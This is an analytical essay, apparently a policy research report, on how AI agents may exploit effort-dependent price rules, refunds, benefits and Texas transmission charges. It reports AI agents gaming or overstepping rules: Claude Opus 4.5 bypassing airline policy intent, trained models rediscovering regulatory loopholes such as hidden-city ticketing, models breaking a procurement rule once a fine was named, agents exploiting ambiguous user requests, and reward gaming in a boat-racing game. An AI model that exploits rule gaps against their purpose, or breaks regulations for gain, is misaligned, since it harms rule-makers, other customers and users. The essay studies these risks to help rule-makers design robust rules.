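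Nobody had told the agent to look for a way round the policy, and in the test it worked for the airline, which stood to lose. Its reasoning mentioned passengers' troubles, such as a death in the family, and Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behaviour. Unlike a battery program that maximises income, an agent can defeat a price rule without a financial goal, by trying to be helpful.

The company seems to have had mixed views of this behaviour. Its launch announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025), called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", but the system card describes the same behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction.

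The airline loses revenue if every passenger upgrades this way, even though a single upgrade looks harmless because the passenger pays the same fare difference as anyone else with a better ticket. Suppose a changeable ticket costs $60 more and one passenger in ten ends up needing a change. The $60 price is meant for people who have to decide before they know whether their plans will change. If 100 passengers buy the changeable ticket in advance, the airline earns an extra $6,000. If they all buy the cheap ticket and upgrade only when they need to, it earns an extra $600. If it also refunds the difference when they move back down, it earns nothing extra.

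Anthropic doesn't report how often the agent did this, and the rate can't be worked out from the test scores. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a corrected version that allowed for the loopholes. But the corrections also fixed unrelated faults, and an older model, Opus 4.1, rose from 63% to 77.9%. The original tasks were also not very reliable, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the test's predecessor. Anthropic did find that the agent stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that its aim was to prevent any route to a change.

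### Training on the rules of real institutions

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems to test whether training can produce this behaviour on a larger scale. Thirty-two were based on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed. The researchers removed the amendments to see whether a model would find the loopholes again. Another 20 systems had planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes into invented worlds.

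In each system, a language model read the rules and the scoring method and wrote a plan. A second model worked out the plan's actions and their consequences, then scored it. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a patch to the rules, and any later plan that broke the patch earned nothing. The instructions never mentioned loopholes, but after a few rounds the list of patches must have hinted at them fairly strongly.

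One of the 32 systems was airline ticketing. The model earned a point for every dollar saved on the fare and 50 points for reaching the destination. It proposed hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller going from A to B buys a cheaper ticket from A to C with a connection in B, and leaves the airport there. It also advised taking only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to C, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking. The plan touched on nine of the ten loopholes that real amendments had addressed.

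The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found, on the same budget of attempts.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted, in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans at once, no training | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and altering earlier plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

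Liu and colleagues emphasise the 61%, and training did give the best result on real regulations. But the 54% in the first row may matter more to a rule-maker, because the untrained model came close just by writing many plans, which anyone with access to a similar model can do. On the planted loopholes, training had no clear advantage.

The model's training data probably also included descriptions of many of these loopholes, since travel websites have discussed hidden-city tickets for years. The invented worlds partly control for this, and the methods still found at least half of the loopholes there. But those loopholes were of familiar types, so training on similar examples may still have helped.

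The usual safeguards did little. The model often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when asked for a high score. When asked to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. Making the scoring penalties 20 times larger delayed the first discovery, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. In five systems, the researchers continued the cycle of exploits and patches for 100 rounds. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end, partly because many patches blocked the wording of a strategy but not the method.

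All of this took place in a simulation run by a language model, and a separate automated judge decided which plans matched which loopholes. The judge agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 sample pairs. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence that the mechanism exists and do not estimate real economic damage.

### Taxpayers that learned to alternate their incomes

*The AI Economist* (2020) describes an older experiment whose agents were not trained on text, so they could not have learned their behaviour from written sources. These simulated workers learned by trial and error how to earn a living in a small artificial economy. Each run had ten tax periods. An AI planner set the tax rates at the start of each period, then collected the tax at the end and shared it out.

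The workers learned to earn a lot in one period and little in the next. This reduced their tax because the tax rate was lower on the highest incomes. If the rate is 40% on the first $100 earned in a period and 20% on anything above that, a worker who earns $100 in each of two periods pays $80 in tax. One who earns $200 and then nothing pays $60. Under rates that rise with income, the worker would pay less tax by keeping a steady income.

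The same thing happened under a tax schedule from a standard economic formula, which also had lower rates at higher incomes. So the loophole came from taxing each period separately while rates fell with income, rather than from a flaw specific to the AI planner. A human worker might know about the loophole and still be unable to use it, because few people can double their income one year and stop work the next. The simulated workers could shift their earnings between periods much more freely.

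*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, trained the workers and the planner together, so that each kept adapting to the other. In simple one-period economies, the planner found the tax that economic theory recommends. In more complicated ones, it balanced equality and productivity better than the alternatives did, even though the workers kept gaming the tax. Some gaming may therefore be tolerable if the rule-maker has allowed for it, but real tax authorities can't rerun the economy until their estimates are right.

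### Language models in electricity markets

*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) describes language-model agents that look up the tariff and the weather, decide when appliances should run and then commit the schedule. In earlier trials, such an agent scheduled a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. But an agent that looks only at the wholesale price can choose the wrong hours in a house with solar panels, because using the home's own power means giving up the payment for exporting it.

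*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) uses a language model to set the rules for local power trading. Every six hours, the model receives a summary of how heavily energy bills weigh on a community, then sets a ceiling and floor for local power prices, a subsidy for poor households and a carbon allowance for each home. Other programs trade on behalf of the households and control their batteries. These programs are trained under the changing limits, so their training rewards whatever pays best within them. The design compares the model with a simple formula and with no intervention, to separate the effect of the model's reasoning from the effect of having any policy at all.

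*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) has the most detailed results on bidding. They simulated a neighbourhood in which ten homes with solar panels sold power to ten homes without. A buyer who failed to trade paid the utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a seller who failed to trade received 10 cents from it, so any price in between benefited both. In each of 100 rounds, every home named a price. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set a single price for all trades, midway between the last matched bid and the last matched ask.

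In one version of the market, the language model GPT-5 mini chose the price for every home. Its input was the home's role, the two utility prices and the results of the last ten rounds. In another version, each home used a simple learning program that mostly repeated whichever price had worked best so far and occasionally tried a random one.

The language-model agents traded successfully from the first round, while the simple programs needed about 40 rounds to reach a similar volume. The simple programs also did much worse when the researchers moved them to a market unlike the one they had learned in. But the price in the language-model market rose from about 14 cents to 18 cents and was still rising at the end. With the simple programs, it settled at about 16.5 cents. In the language-model market, a buyer's gain from each kilowatt-hour therefore fell from 6 cents to 2, while a seller's rose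 from 4 to 8. The volume of trade stayed high, so the price rise mainly moved money from buyers to sellers.

Lotfi and colleagues attribute the price rise to the buyers' lack of a good alternative. Buyers kept bidding high because the utility charged 20 cents, and each sale suggested to sellers that buyers would pay a little more. This explanation is incomplete, because the sellers' alternative was just as poor. A seller who missed a trade got only 10 cents, so buyers could have pushed the price down by the same reasoning. The price may have risen because of how this particular model plays the two roles, which a test with several models could check.

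The paper also compares the result with a theoretical equilibrium of 15 cents, at which no home would gain by changing its own bid. Other prices in this auction have the same property. If all 20 homes named 18 cents, a buyer who offered less would lose the trade and pay 20 cents, and a seller who asked for more would receive 10 cents. The agents may therefore have been moving towards another stable price that favoured sellers, without agreeing on anything or breaking a rule of the auction.

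## Whether the electricity record predicts the behaviour of AI agents

The bidding experiment put AI agents into an electricity market, but most of the evidence from electricity concerns thermostats, batteries and bitcoin mines. Extending it to agents that deal with airlines, card companies or tax offices takes an argument with five premises:

1. Many price rules outside electricity work only because of effort cost.
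2. AI agents lower that cost.
3. Agents take any gain that exceeds the cost that remains.
4. Agents built on a few models act alike.
5. Rule-makers revise rules more slowly than agents adapt.

If all five hold, rules that are safe with people will fail with agents.

### Refunds that few people used to claim

Credit-card price protection provided something close to a test of the first premise before AI agents existed. Many cards offered this benefit, which refunded the difference if the price of a purchase fell within a set period. Customers had to keep checking prices and file a claim. Apps such as Earny began to search customers' emails for receipts and file the claims automatically.

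Citi reported nearly 25,000 refunds worth $787,000 in 2015, according to Bank Automation News. In 2017 it paid more than 575,000, worth $18.7 million, as reported in The Points Guy's *Explosion in Claims Force Changes to Credit Card Price Protection Policies* (2018). The average refund rose only from $31 to about $32.50, so nearly all the growth came from extra claims. (The 2015 figure may not cover the whole year.)

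In July 2018 Citi cut the most a customer could claim under price protection in a year from $2,500 to $1,000, and Chase began removing the benefit from its cards. Neither bank blamed the apps. Chase said it sometimes had to retire "lesser used benefits", which is hard to reconcile with an employee of a large card issuer calling the growth in claims "explosive". Discover kept its price protection. Its customers had to phone before they could claim, which the apps couldn't easily do for them.

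Many rules don't depend on effort. A bridge toll, for example, charges every car that crosses, however busy the driver is. Other rules require effort on purpose. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) restates Nichols and Zeckhauser's 1982 result that a deliberate nuisance, or "ordeal", can improve a tax or benefit system by getting people to sort themselves. A long queue for free food, for example, puts off people who don't need it. The ordeal has to deter the right people and also make the rest of the system better at telling people apart. If an AI agent does the queuing, the ordeal mostly sorts people by whether they have an agent.

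### Falling effort in government services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for the second premise. It collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which requests to a public service became more numerous or more complex, and officials or a reputable outside source attributed this to AI. For instance, some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. People there now contest refused benefits more often because it has become easy, though there is no evidence that they win more often.

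The dataset can't show how much of the growth AI caused. The researchers included only cases that somebody had already blamed on AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. In almost every case, people used AI to write the text and did everything else by hand. Writing has clearly become easier. Finding the right form, filling it in and following it up may become easier next, but Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents doing that work on any scale.

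They think the most exposed services are those that pay well and have complicated applications, such as court claims and tax returns, because friction rather than design has protected them. Budgets can depend on friction too. For example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of eligible people who claimed in the past.

### The smallest refund worth pursuing

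Agents cost money to run, whereas a thermostat's response to a price costs almost nothing. Let *a* be the cost of running the agent for one attempt, *e* the value of any effort the owner still has to make, *p* the chance that the attempt works, and *R* the refund. The attempt is worth making if

*p* × *R* > *a* + *e*, or *R* > (*a* + *e*) / *p*

Estimates of *a* vary widely. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents that operated a computer used between 84,000 and 265,000 tokens per task, nearly all of them input. According to *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), list prices in October 2026 ran from 6 cents to $10 per million input tokens, so such a task would cost between half a cent and $2.65. Harder work costs more. In the same study, the average data-analysis task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with the Chinese model GLM. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the average task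 cost 51 cents with GPT-6.1-sol and 3 cents with DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

The table gives the smallest refund worth pursuing at three of these costs. For comparison, the last row gives the figure for a person who spends 15 minutes on each claim and values their time at $20 an hour.

| Cost of one attempt | Every attempt works | One in ten works | One in ten works, and the owner spends a minute on each |
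|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 3 cents | 30 cents | $3.63 |
| 51 cents | 51 cents | $5.10 | $8.43 |
| $8.46 | $8.46 | $84.60 | $87.93 |
| $5 (person, no agent) | $5 | $50 | – |

At $8.46, the agent costs as much as 25 minutes of its owner's time, so the owner might as well make the claim. With the cheapest model, a 30-cent refund is worth pursuing even if nine attempts in ten fail. But if the owner has to spend a minute checking each attempt, the smallest worthwhile refund rises to $3.63, and more than nine-tenths of that covers the owner's time. A step that needs a person's attention therefore protects a rule much more than the price of computing does.

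Costs are also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that on the same coding problem, an agent's most expensive run generally costs twice as much as its cheapest. This might deter some owners from pursuing very small sums, though repeating a task makes it cheaper. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) estimates that a browser agent spends 10 to 53 cents on a task, but almost nothing if it can reuse a route that it or another agent has already worked out. If an agent spends $8.46 writing a script and 1,000 customers split the cost, each pays less than a cent.

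Earny removed the risk for its customers differently, by taking 25% of each month's refunds and charging nothing else. Customers therefore had no reason to turn down even a small refund, such as the 77-cent one that The Points Guy mentions in a review of the app.

### Raising the bar

A rule-maker who expects people to respond more can demand more of them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a "jury", which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "contestant", who changes what the jury sees if the change costs less than acceptance is worth. This is the effort-cost model with a rule-maker who plans for the response.

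Their example is a school that has noticed children from homes with many books do well. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books, a place is worth $500 to a family, and a book costs $10. Families will buy up to 49 books to get in, so the school should require at least 100. If books cost $1, it should require 550, and if they are free, no requirement will work.

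Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a rule arbitrarily close to the best possible one if the cost of changing position depends on the difference between what the new position costs and what the old one was worth, as it does with books. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is only better than those close to it.

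Raising the requirement is also wasteful. A family that already had 51 books, and deserved the place, now has to buy 49 more. If books are cheaper, less money is wasted on each one, but the requirement goes up. A family that doesn't know to buy more books loses its place.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies hiring when some applicants can polish their applications much more easily than others and the employer can't tell which ones. As this difference grows, the best hiring rule comes to depend on what the employer can observe for itself, such as work history, and not on what applicants submit. An optional written route for applicants who would otherwise be rejected can recover most of the small benefit that submissions still offer. The proof assumes that skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job, which may not always be true.

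For price rules, this suggests that forms will be least informative while agents are spreading, when some claimants have a good agent and others have none. A rule that bases payment on a meter reading would be less affected.

### Whether agents take the gain

The third premise treats agents as pure optimizers, but their makers can train them to respect a rule's purpose, and many try to. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models in a case where the user gained if the model ignored that purpose. Each model worked as a company's purchasing assistant, was told to watch costs, and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. For purchases over $1,000, a state regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

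Across all the conditions, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, though five models still complied every time. The models that changed seem to have treated the requirement as a prohibition until a fine was named, and then as a price.

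This is a harder test than gaming, because the agent has to break a rule, not just use a gap in it. But ten of the models were open-weight models that companies choose for reasons such as cost, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that restraint varies with the model and the wording, but weak evidence about any current product.

An agent can also exploit an ambiguous request at the expense of the person making it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes an agent instructed to keep as many gold rings as it can. When a user asks for "some" of them, the agent can hand over just one, although the user almost certainly wanted more. When their instructions conflicted with a user's request in this way, the models tended to choose the interpretation that suited their instructions.

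Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* why more careful drafting doesn't remove this problem. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will still walk round a vase in the way, because law and custom supply the missing term, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. They conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conjecture that agents will need some way to consult the outside norms people use to fill the gaps.

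Language models can respect a rule's purpose to some extent. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using loopholes in an airline's ticket policy once the policy stated its aim. But price rules involve two contracts, one between the customer and the rule-maker and another between the customer and the agent, and developers have more reason to work on the second. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent dealing with outsiders must stay loyal to the person it represents, and *Loyal Agents* (2026) provides 10,298 test cases for such loyalty. This aim is reasonable because outsiders will try to trick agents into giving away money or information. But a loyal agent still has no obvious reason to protect a card company's refund budget. The third premise is too strong as a claim about every agent, but a rule-maker can't choose which agents its customers use.

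### When the agent also finds the strategy

People devised the strategies in the electricity cases, but AI researchers have long known of systems that find their own. In what researchers call specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal without doing what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a program for points. The program learned to circle a group of targets, scoring repeatedly, and never finished the race.

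An agent that can search for gaps at low cost makes smaller gaps worth finding. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to study a rule and finds a gap worth $50 to each customer. The work is profitable only if the expert can sell the result to more than 400 people. If an agent can do the same search for $20, one customer is enough. The flaw at the Rumford mill brought in millions, so it was worth a consultant's time. Most refund schemes and discounts never have been, and their gaps may have survived only because nobody looked for them.

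The evidence that agents can exploit rules outside simple games is mixed but growing. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview found what appears to be a new and workable way to reduce tax, although no model produced workable schemes consistently. The o1-preview model is now more than two years old. Liu and colleagues repeated their training on four other open models, which found 46% to 52% of the loopholes that real authorities had closed, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

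One of the simulations used a 1984 American law on generic medicines. The first loophole the model found let a drug company delay a cheaper rival repeatedly, by 30 months each time. Congress had closed it in 2003. The next kind was one the Supreme Court had ruled on in 2013, and later ones were addressed by bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026. The model had probably read about all of these, so this is partly recall, but a customer who wants to make money from a loophole won't care whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

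Tax schemes need an expert to check them because mistakes are expensive, but refund claims usually don't. If a rejected claim costs nothing, an agent can try fifty versions and keep the one that works.

### How alike agents are

On the fourth premise, several studies measure whether AI models make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of two forecasters built on the same model at about 0.68. Ten such forecasters are worth

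10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models that agreed on about 60% of their wrong answers.

These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. In the comparison of the three companies, an error is the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two people who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however differently they think, because only the outcomes vary. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) makes a more useful comparison, between language models and people. It found that the models' choices were substantially more alike than people's when nobody gained by agreeing or disagreeing.

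Different models behave differently, as the toner experiment found. This variety may not do much to prevent a shadow peak, because the cheap hours start at 10 pm whichever model reads the tariff. It could make gaming worse, because ten different models will search more of a rule for loopholes than ten copies of one model, and their users can then share whatever any of them finds. So the argument doesn't need its fourth premise, except where the harm comes from many agents acting at the same moment.

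### How quickly rules change

Companies can change their own terms in months, as Citi did with refunds and Anthropic with subscriptions. Legislatures are slower. Congress took 19 years to close the first of the loopholes in its law on generic medicines. Schmitz and colleagues found that in 14 of their 84 cases, officials had already added friction, such as fees or limits on access. Such friction works quickly but also keeps out poorer and less confident people. Redesigning a service can take years, and the 13 redesigns in the dataset were all small.

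Rule-makers can use AI too. In 21 of the cases, officials had adopted AI tools, nearly always for a single step, such as spotting fake medical certificates. AI should help officials notice odd patterns and draft amendments sooner, but it won't do much to shorten consultation periods, hearings or votes, which take up most of the time when a public body changes a rule.

Frequent revision can also fail by itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that change what they forecast. Suppose a delivery firm predicts how many orders it will get in a quiet hour and offers a bigger discount when it expects fewer. Each week, it replaces its forecast with the number of orders it received. Each extra order in the forecast shrinks the discount enough to lose half an order if the customers are human, or 1.2 orders if they are agents, which respond more strongly.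 A forecast of 100 would be correct in both cases, but the firm starts at 120.

| Week | Forecast with people | Forecast with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 90 | 76 |
| 3 | 105 | 129 |
| 4 | 98 | 65 |
| 5 | 101 | 142 |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating settles down if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* is how strongly the population reacts to a change in the forecast, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the formula that penalises forecasting errors, and *β* limits how fast that formula's slope can change. For the ordinary squared error in this example, the limit is 1. *ε* is 0.5 for people, which is below the limit, and 1.2 for agents, which is above it. Above the limit, updating may not settle. If the firm moved its forecast only halfway each week, however, the agents' column would run 120, 98, 100.

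*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. If each update is suitably restrained, retraining settles even under very strong feedback, provided that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the rule. Retraining finds the direction of that part, though not necessarily its size. Some people will want a meal delivered whatever the discount, so the firm has a stable signal to learn from. Claims that agents make only because they found a refund don't provide such a signal.

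### Where agents make a good rule better

Many economists expect agents to improve markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents will make it easier to search, communicate and make contracts, so some market designs that are too much trouble for people will become practical. They also expect congestion and deliberately confusing prices, and leave the net effect open. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) adds that agents can ask sellers detailed questions before buying, so consumers learn more as well as searching more easily. But *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) says congestion might wipe out the gains from easier searching.

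The electricity trials support the hopeful view in one important respect. In the Canadian trial, central control raised the response to the same rewards from about 5% to 26%, which is a better result if the price is right.

Suppose a utility pays customers 20 cents for each kilowatt-hour they avoid using, and they would otherwise use 100 million kilowatt-hours while the payment is offered. If each avoided kilowatt-hour saves the utility 25 cents, the utility earns $250,000 when customers cut their use by 5% and $1.3 million when they cut it by 26%. If each saves only 5 cents, the utility loses $750,000 and $3.9 million instead. With human customers, the bad rule might have stayed in place for years, causing a small, unexplained loss.

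Higher take-up of a benefit can also be what lawmakers wanted. If a million people are entitled to $200 each and 60% claim it, the benefit costs $120 million. If agents filled in the forms, 90% might claim it, and the cost would rise to $180 million. A budget based on the 60% rate would be $60 million short, but the extra money would go to people the benefit was meant for.

A price rule is likely to fail with AI agents if it pays more than a response is worth and the effort of responding has kept the number of responses down. If the payment matches the value of the response, agents should make the rule work better, unless so many respond at once that this value changes.

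### Predictions that could prove wrong

The argument implies that agents will first exploit refunds and price guarantees that customers claim online, because the payment is certain, a failed attempt is free and they don't have to operate any equipment. Rules that require a telephone call should last a little longer, but only until agents routinely make the calls. Inflated baselines should come later, since they require control of a battery or another large device.

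| Prediction for the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| At least five large retailers, airlines or card companies have capped, charged for or withdrawn a refund or price guarantee after claims at least doubled | Fewer than five, although agents that file claims are in common use |
| Automated claims have forced changes to refund rules before home batteries cause a documented baseline loss of $10 million | The battery loss comes first |
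| More of the 84 government services have added a fee or a limit than have gone through a full redesign | Redesigns are at least as common |
| In randomised trials of prices that match the cost of supply, homes with agents respond at least twice as strongly as homes without | A smaller difference, or none |

The first prediction is the most useful test. If millions of people have agents that can file claims and the claim rate barely changes, then either the agents still need too much supervision or they are not claiming the money available. The last prediction is the most certain, since simpler devices have already behaved that way. The third is the least certain, because governments may find it easier to use AI themselves than to make either of the changes it predicts.

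## How to test and repair a price rule

Citi and Anthropic changed their terms only after customers' software had run up the cost. Rule-makers can find many such problems earlier by working out what a customer who never tires would do under a draft rule.

### A test to run before adoption

Let *x* be a customer's pattern of use and *B*(*x*, *r*) the bill for it at the rate *r*. *D*(*x*) is the real cost of changing behaviour, such as lost production or wear on a battery, *e* is the effort cost of one action and *n*(*x*) is the number of actions. The customer chooses the *x* that minimises

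*B*(*x*, *r*) + *D*(*x*) + *e* × *n*(*x*)

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the bill and every action open to the customer, including unhelpful ones such as using more power on ordinary days.
2. Set *e* to zero and solve for the best *x*. *D* stays in, because software doesn't make a stopped factory earn money.
3. Assume that every customer with suitable equipment does the same, then recompute the peaks, the revenue and the rate that recovers the cost.
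4. Solve again at the new rate until the answers stop changing, and see what has happened to everyone else's bill.

If the answers never settle, as with the simulated customers who kept switching periods together, that is itself a warning. If they do settle, the rule-maker can subtract the actual reduction in cost from what the flexible customers save to find how much cost has been shifted.

It helps to run the test again with *e* at its old, human value. The difference between the two results is the part of the rule's performance that depends on people not bothering to exploit it.

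### A 100 MW load in Texas

The 100 MW bitcoin mine from earlier earns $40 per megawatt-hour after paying for its power. The transmission rate for a large customer of Oncor, a Texas utility, was $68,550 per megawatt a year in January 2026, according to the Retail Electric Providers for Affordable, Innovative Rates. At that rate, the mine owes $6.86 million a year if it runs through all four summer peaks.

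In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed to replace 4CP with 12CP, which uses the 30-minute interval with the highest demand in each month from October to September. Demand is lower in mild months, so the commission would divide the same cost by a smaller average peak. Assuming the twelve peaks average 90% of the four summer ones, the rate would rise to about $76,200 and the full bill to $7.62 million.

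NRG, a power company and retailer, wanted something stronger and suggested either twelve four-hour peaks or a one-hour peak every day of the year. The proposal's own stronger measure is a minimum bill that new large customers would owe even if they used no power during the peaks.

For the table, we assume that the mine shuts for three hours on the ten days of each counted month when a peak is most likely, or for six hours if the interval lasts four hours. Under the daily charge, we assume that it shuts for three hours every day and is shut during nine out of ten daily peaks. We also assume that the daily peaks average 75% of the summer peaks.

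| Charge | Hours shut per year | Charge avoided | Lost production | Net saving | Avoidance pays if a megawatt-hour earns less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4CP, 15 minutes | 120 | $6.86m | $0.48m | $6.38m | $571 |
| 12CP, 30 minutes | 360 | $7.62m | $1.44m | $6.18m | $212 |
| 12 peaks of four hours | 720 | $7.62m | $2.88m | $4.74m | $106 |
| 365 daily peaks | 1,095 | $8.23m | $4.38m | $3.85m | $75 |
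| Minimum bill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Under 12CP, the mine shuts down three times as often but keeps 97% of the saving. Even if there were a separate charge for every day of the year, the mine would still be better off shutting down to avoid the charges.

### Measuring over more moments

The last column shows some benefit from 12CP. A factory that earns $400 from each megawatt-hour would avoid the charge under 4CP and pay it under 12CP. So would a data centre that pays $300 more per megawatt-hour to run its backup generators than to buy from the grid. 12CP also gives customers a reason to cut back in winter.

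These thresholds depend on how well customers can forecast. If better software let them catch each month's peak with five shutdowns instead of ten, the 12CP threshold would double to about $423, and both the factory and the data centre would go back to avoiding the charge. A rule-maker who counts on false alarms to discourage avoidance is relying on avoidance taking effort, and should run the test with a better forecast than anyone has today.

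Basing the charge on more peaks also wastes more production if loads still shut down to avoid it. If 3,500 MW of loads like this mine respond, their lost production rises from about $17 million a year under 4CP to $50 million under 12CP. Nobody gains from that extra $33 million unless the added shutdowns let Texas build fewer transmission lines.

Commission staff thought the 15-minute interval too narrow, according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), a law firm's summary. Lengthening it to 30 minutes would mostly affect a customer with a near-perfect forecast, which would have to stop for six hours a year instead of one. A customer that already stays off for three hours covers a 30-minute interval as easily as a 15-minute one.

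### When every flexible load avoids the peaks

The third step of the test is to assume that everyone who can use this strategy does. Suppose existing customers use 80,000 MW at the peaks, the network costs $5.5 billion a year, and 10,000 MW of new flexible loads arrive. Zhou, Xia and colleagues' estimate for Texan data centres implies about $69 million a year in new lines for each 1,000 MW, which adds $694 million to the network's annual cost.

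| | Demand that pays | Yearly cost | Rate per kilowatt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new loads | 80,000 MW | $5.50bn | $68.75 | – |
| New loads avoid every peak | 80,000 MW | $6.19bn | $77.43 | +12.6% |
| New loads pay in full | 90,000 MW | $6.19bn | $68.82 | +0.1% |

If the new loads all resemble the mine, the middle row shows the outcome under 4CP and, roughly, under 12CP. The last row shows the outcome under the minimum bill, where the new customers pay almost exactly the costs they add. This is partly luck, because the estimated cost of new lines happens to be close to the current rate.

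Avoidance gets harder as more customers try it, because the peak moves. To be safe, the new loads have to stay off whenever everyone else is using more than 70,000 MW, which might be eight hours on a hot day. Even if the mine had to shut down for eight hours on ten days of every month, it would lose $3.84 million of production a year, about half of what it saves under 12CP.

### Charging for reserved capacity

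Under the July proposal, a new large customer would agree on a "contracted peak demand" with the utility before connecting. Each month it would pay for the greatest of its full contracted demand, its highest use in the past year, and its use at the twelve peaks. Billing would start when the capacity becomes available, even if the customer hadn't switched anything on, and would run for 240 consecutive monthly payments.

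The 100 MW mine would owe about $7.62 million a year whatever it did at the peaks, or $152 million over the 20 years if the rate stayed the same. Shutting down would not lower the transmission charge, so the optimizer will instead try to minimize the contracted figure.

The designer wants some of that to happen. A data centre that installs a battery and signs for 80 MW instead of 100 needs a smaller connection. But the designer doesn't want companies to split one site into two to avoid the rule. The 2025 law behind the proposal starts from a threshold of 75 MW, so a company that built two separate 50 MW mines might escape the minimum bill and go on avoiding the peaks, depending on how the commission treats linked sites. The minimum also covers only customers subject to the new connection standards, so mines that connected earlier could probably keep avoiding the charge.

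The main drawback of reserving capacity this way is that the customer carries the risk. A data centre that closed after five years would still owe about $114 million for the remaining fifteen. That will deter speculators, and probably some sound projects too. According to *AEP Ohio Says It's Slashing Its Data Center Pipeline*, a post on the industry forum Energy Central, AEP Ohio makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, and the company says its list of proposed data centres has shrunk dramatically. We can't tell from the drop how many of the lost projects were real.

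In California, CLECA, an association of large electricity users, wants regulators to limit tougher minimum charges to speculative data-centre projects and any other customers shown to carry similar risks. That is reasonable for an old factory that has used its lines steadily for decades, but customers near the boundary between the two groups will try to qualify for the lower charges.

### What Texas has decided so far

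Texas had been moving towards this proposal for a year. In its slides, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) listed options including seasonal peaks, longer intervals and a share of costs that nobody could avoid, and noted that the market monitor wanted 4CP changed. In March 2026, the commission's staff suggested a minimum charge lasting 10 to 15 years, reasoning that ordinary growth in demand would be using the new lines by then. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers* that staff outlined a minimum payment again in May. The July text raised the period to at least 20 years.

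The law requires the commission to amend its rules by 31 December 2026, and BTW Media reported in July that the commission expected to finish by December. It appears not to have held a final vote by 5 December. On 18 September, it adopted a separate rule on the conditions for connecting large loads. According to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, the commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee from that rule and gave projects longer to start drawing power. The July proposal would have used connection fees to lower everyone's transmission rate, so that part of the proposal may now raise little or no money.

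The cost rule could become less strict in the same way. The commission asked for comments on whether the minimum should shrink over the 20 years and whether to set it below the full contracted demand.

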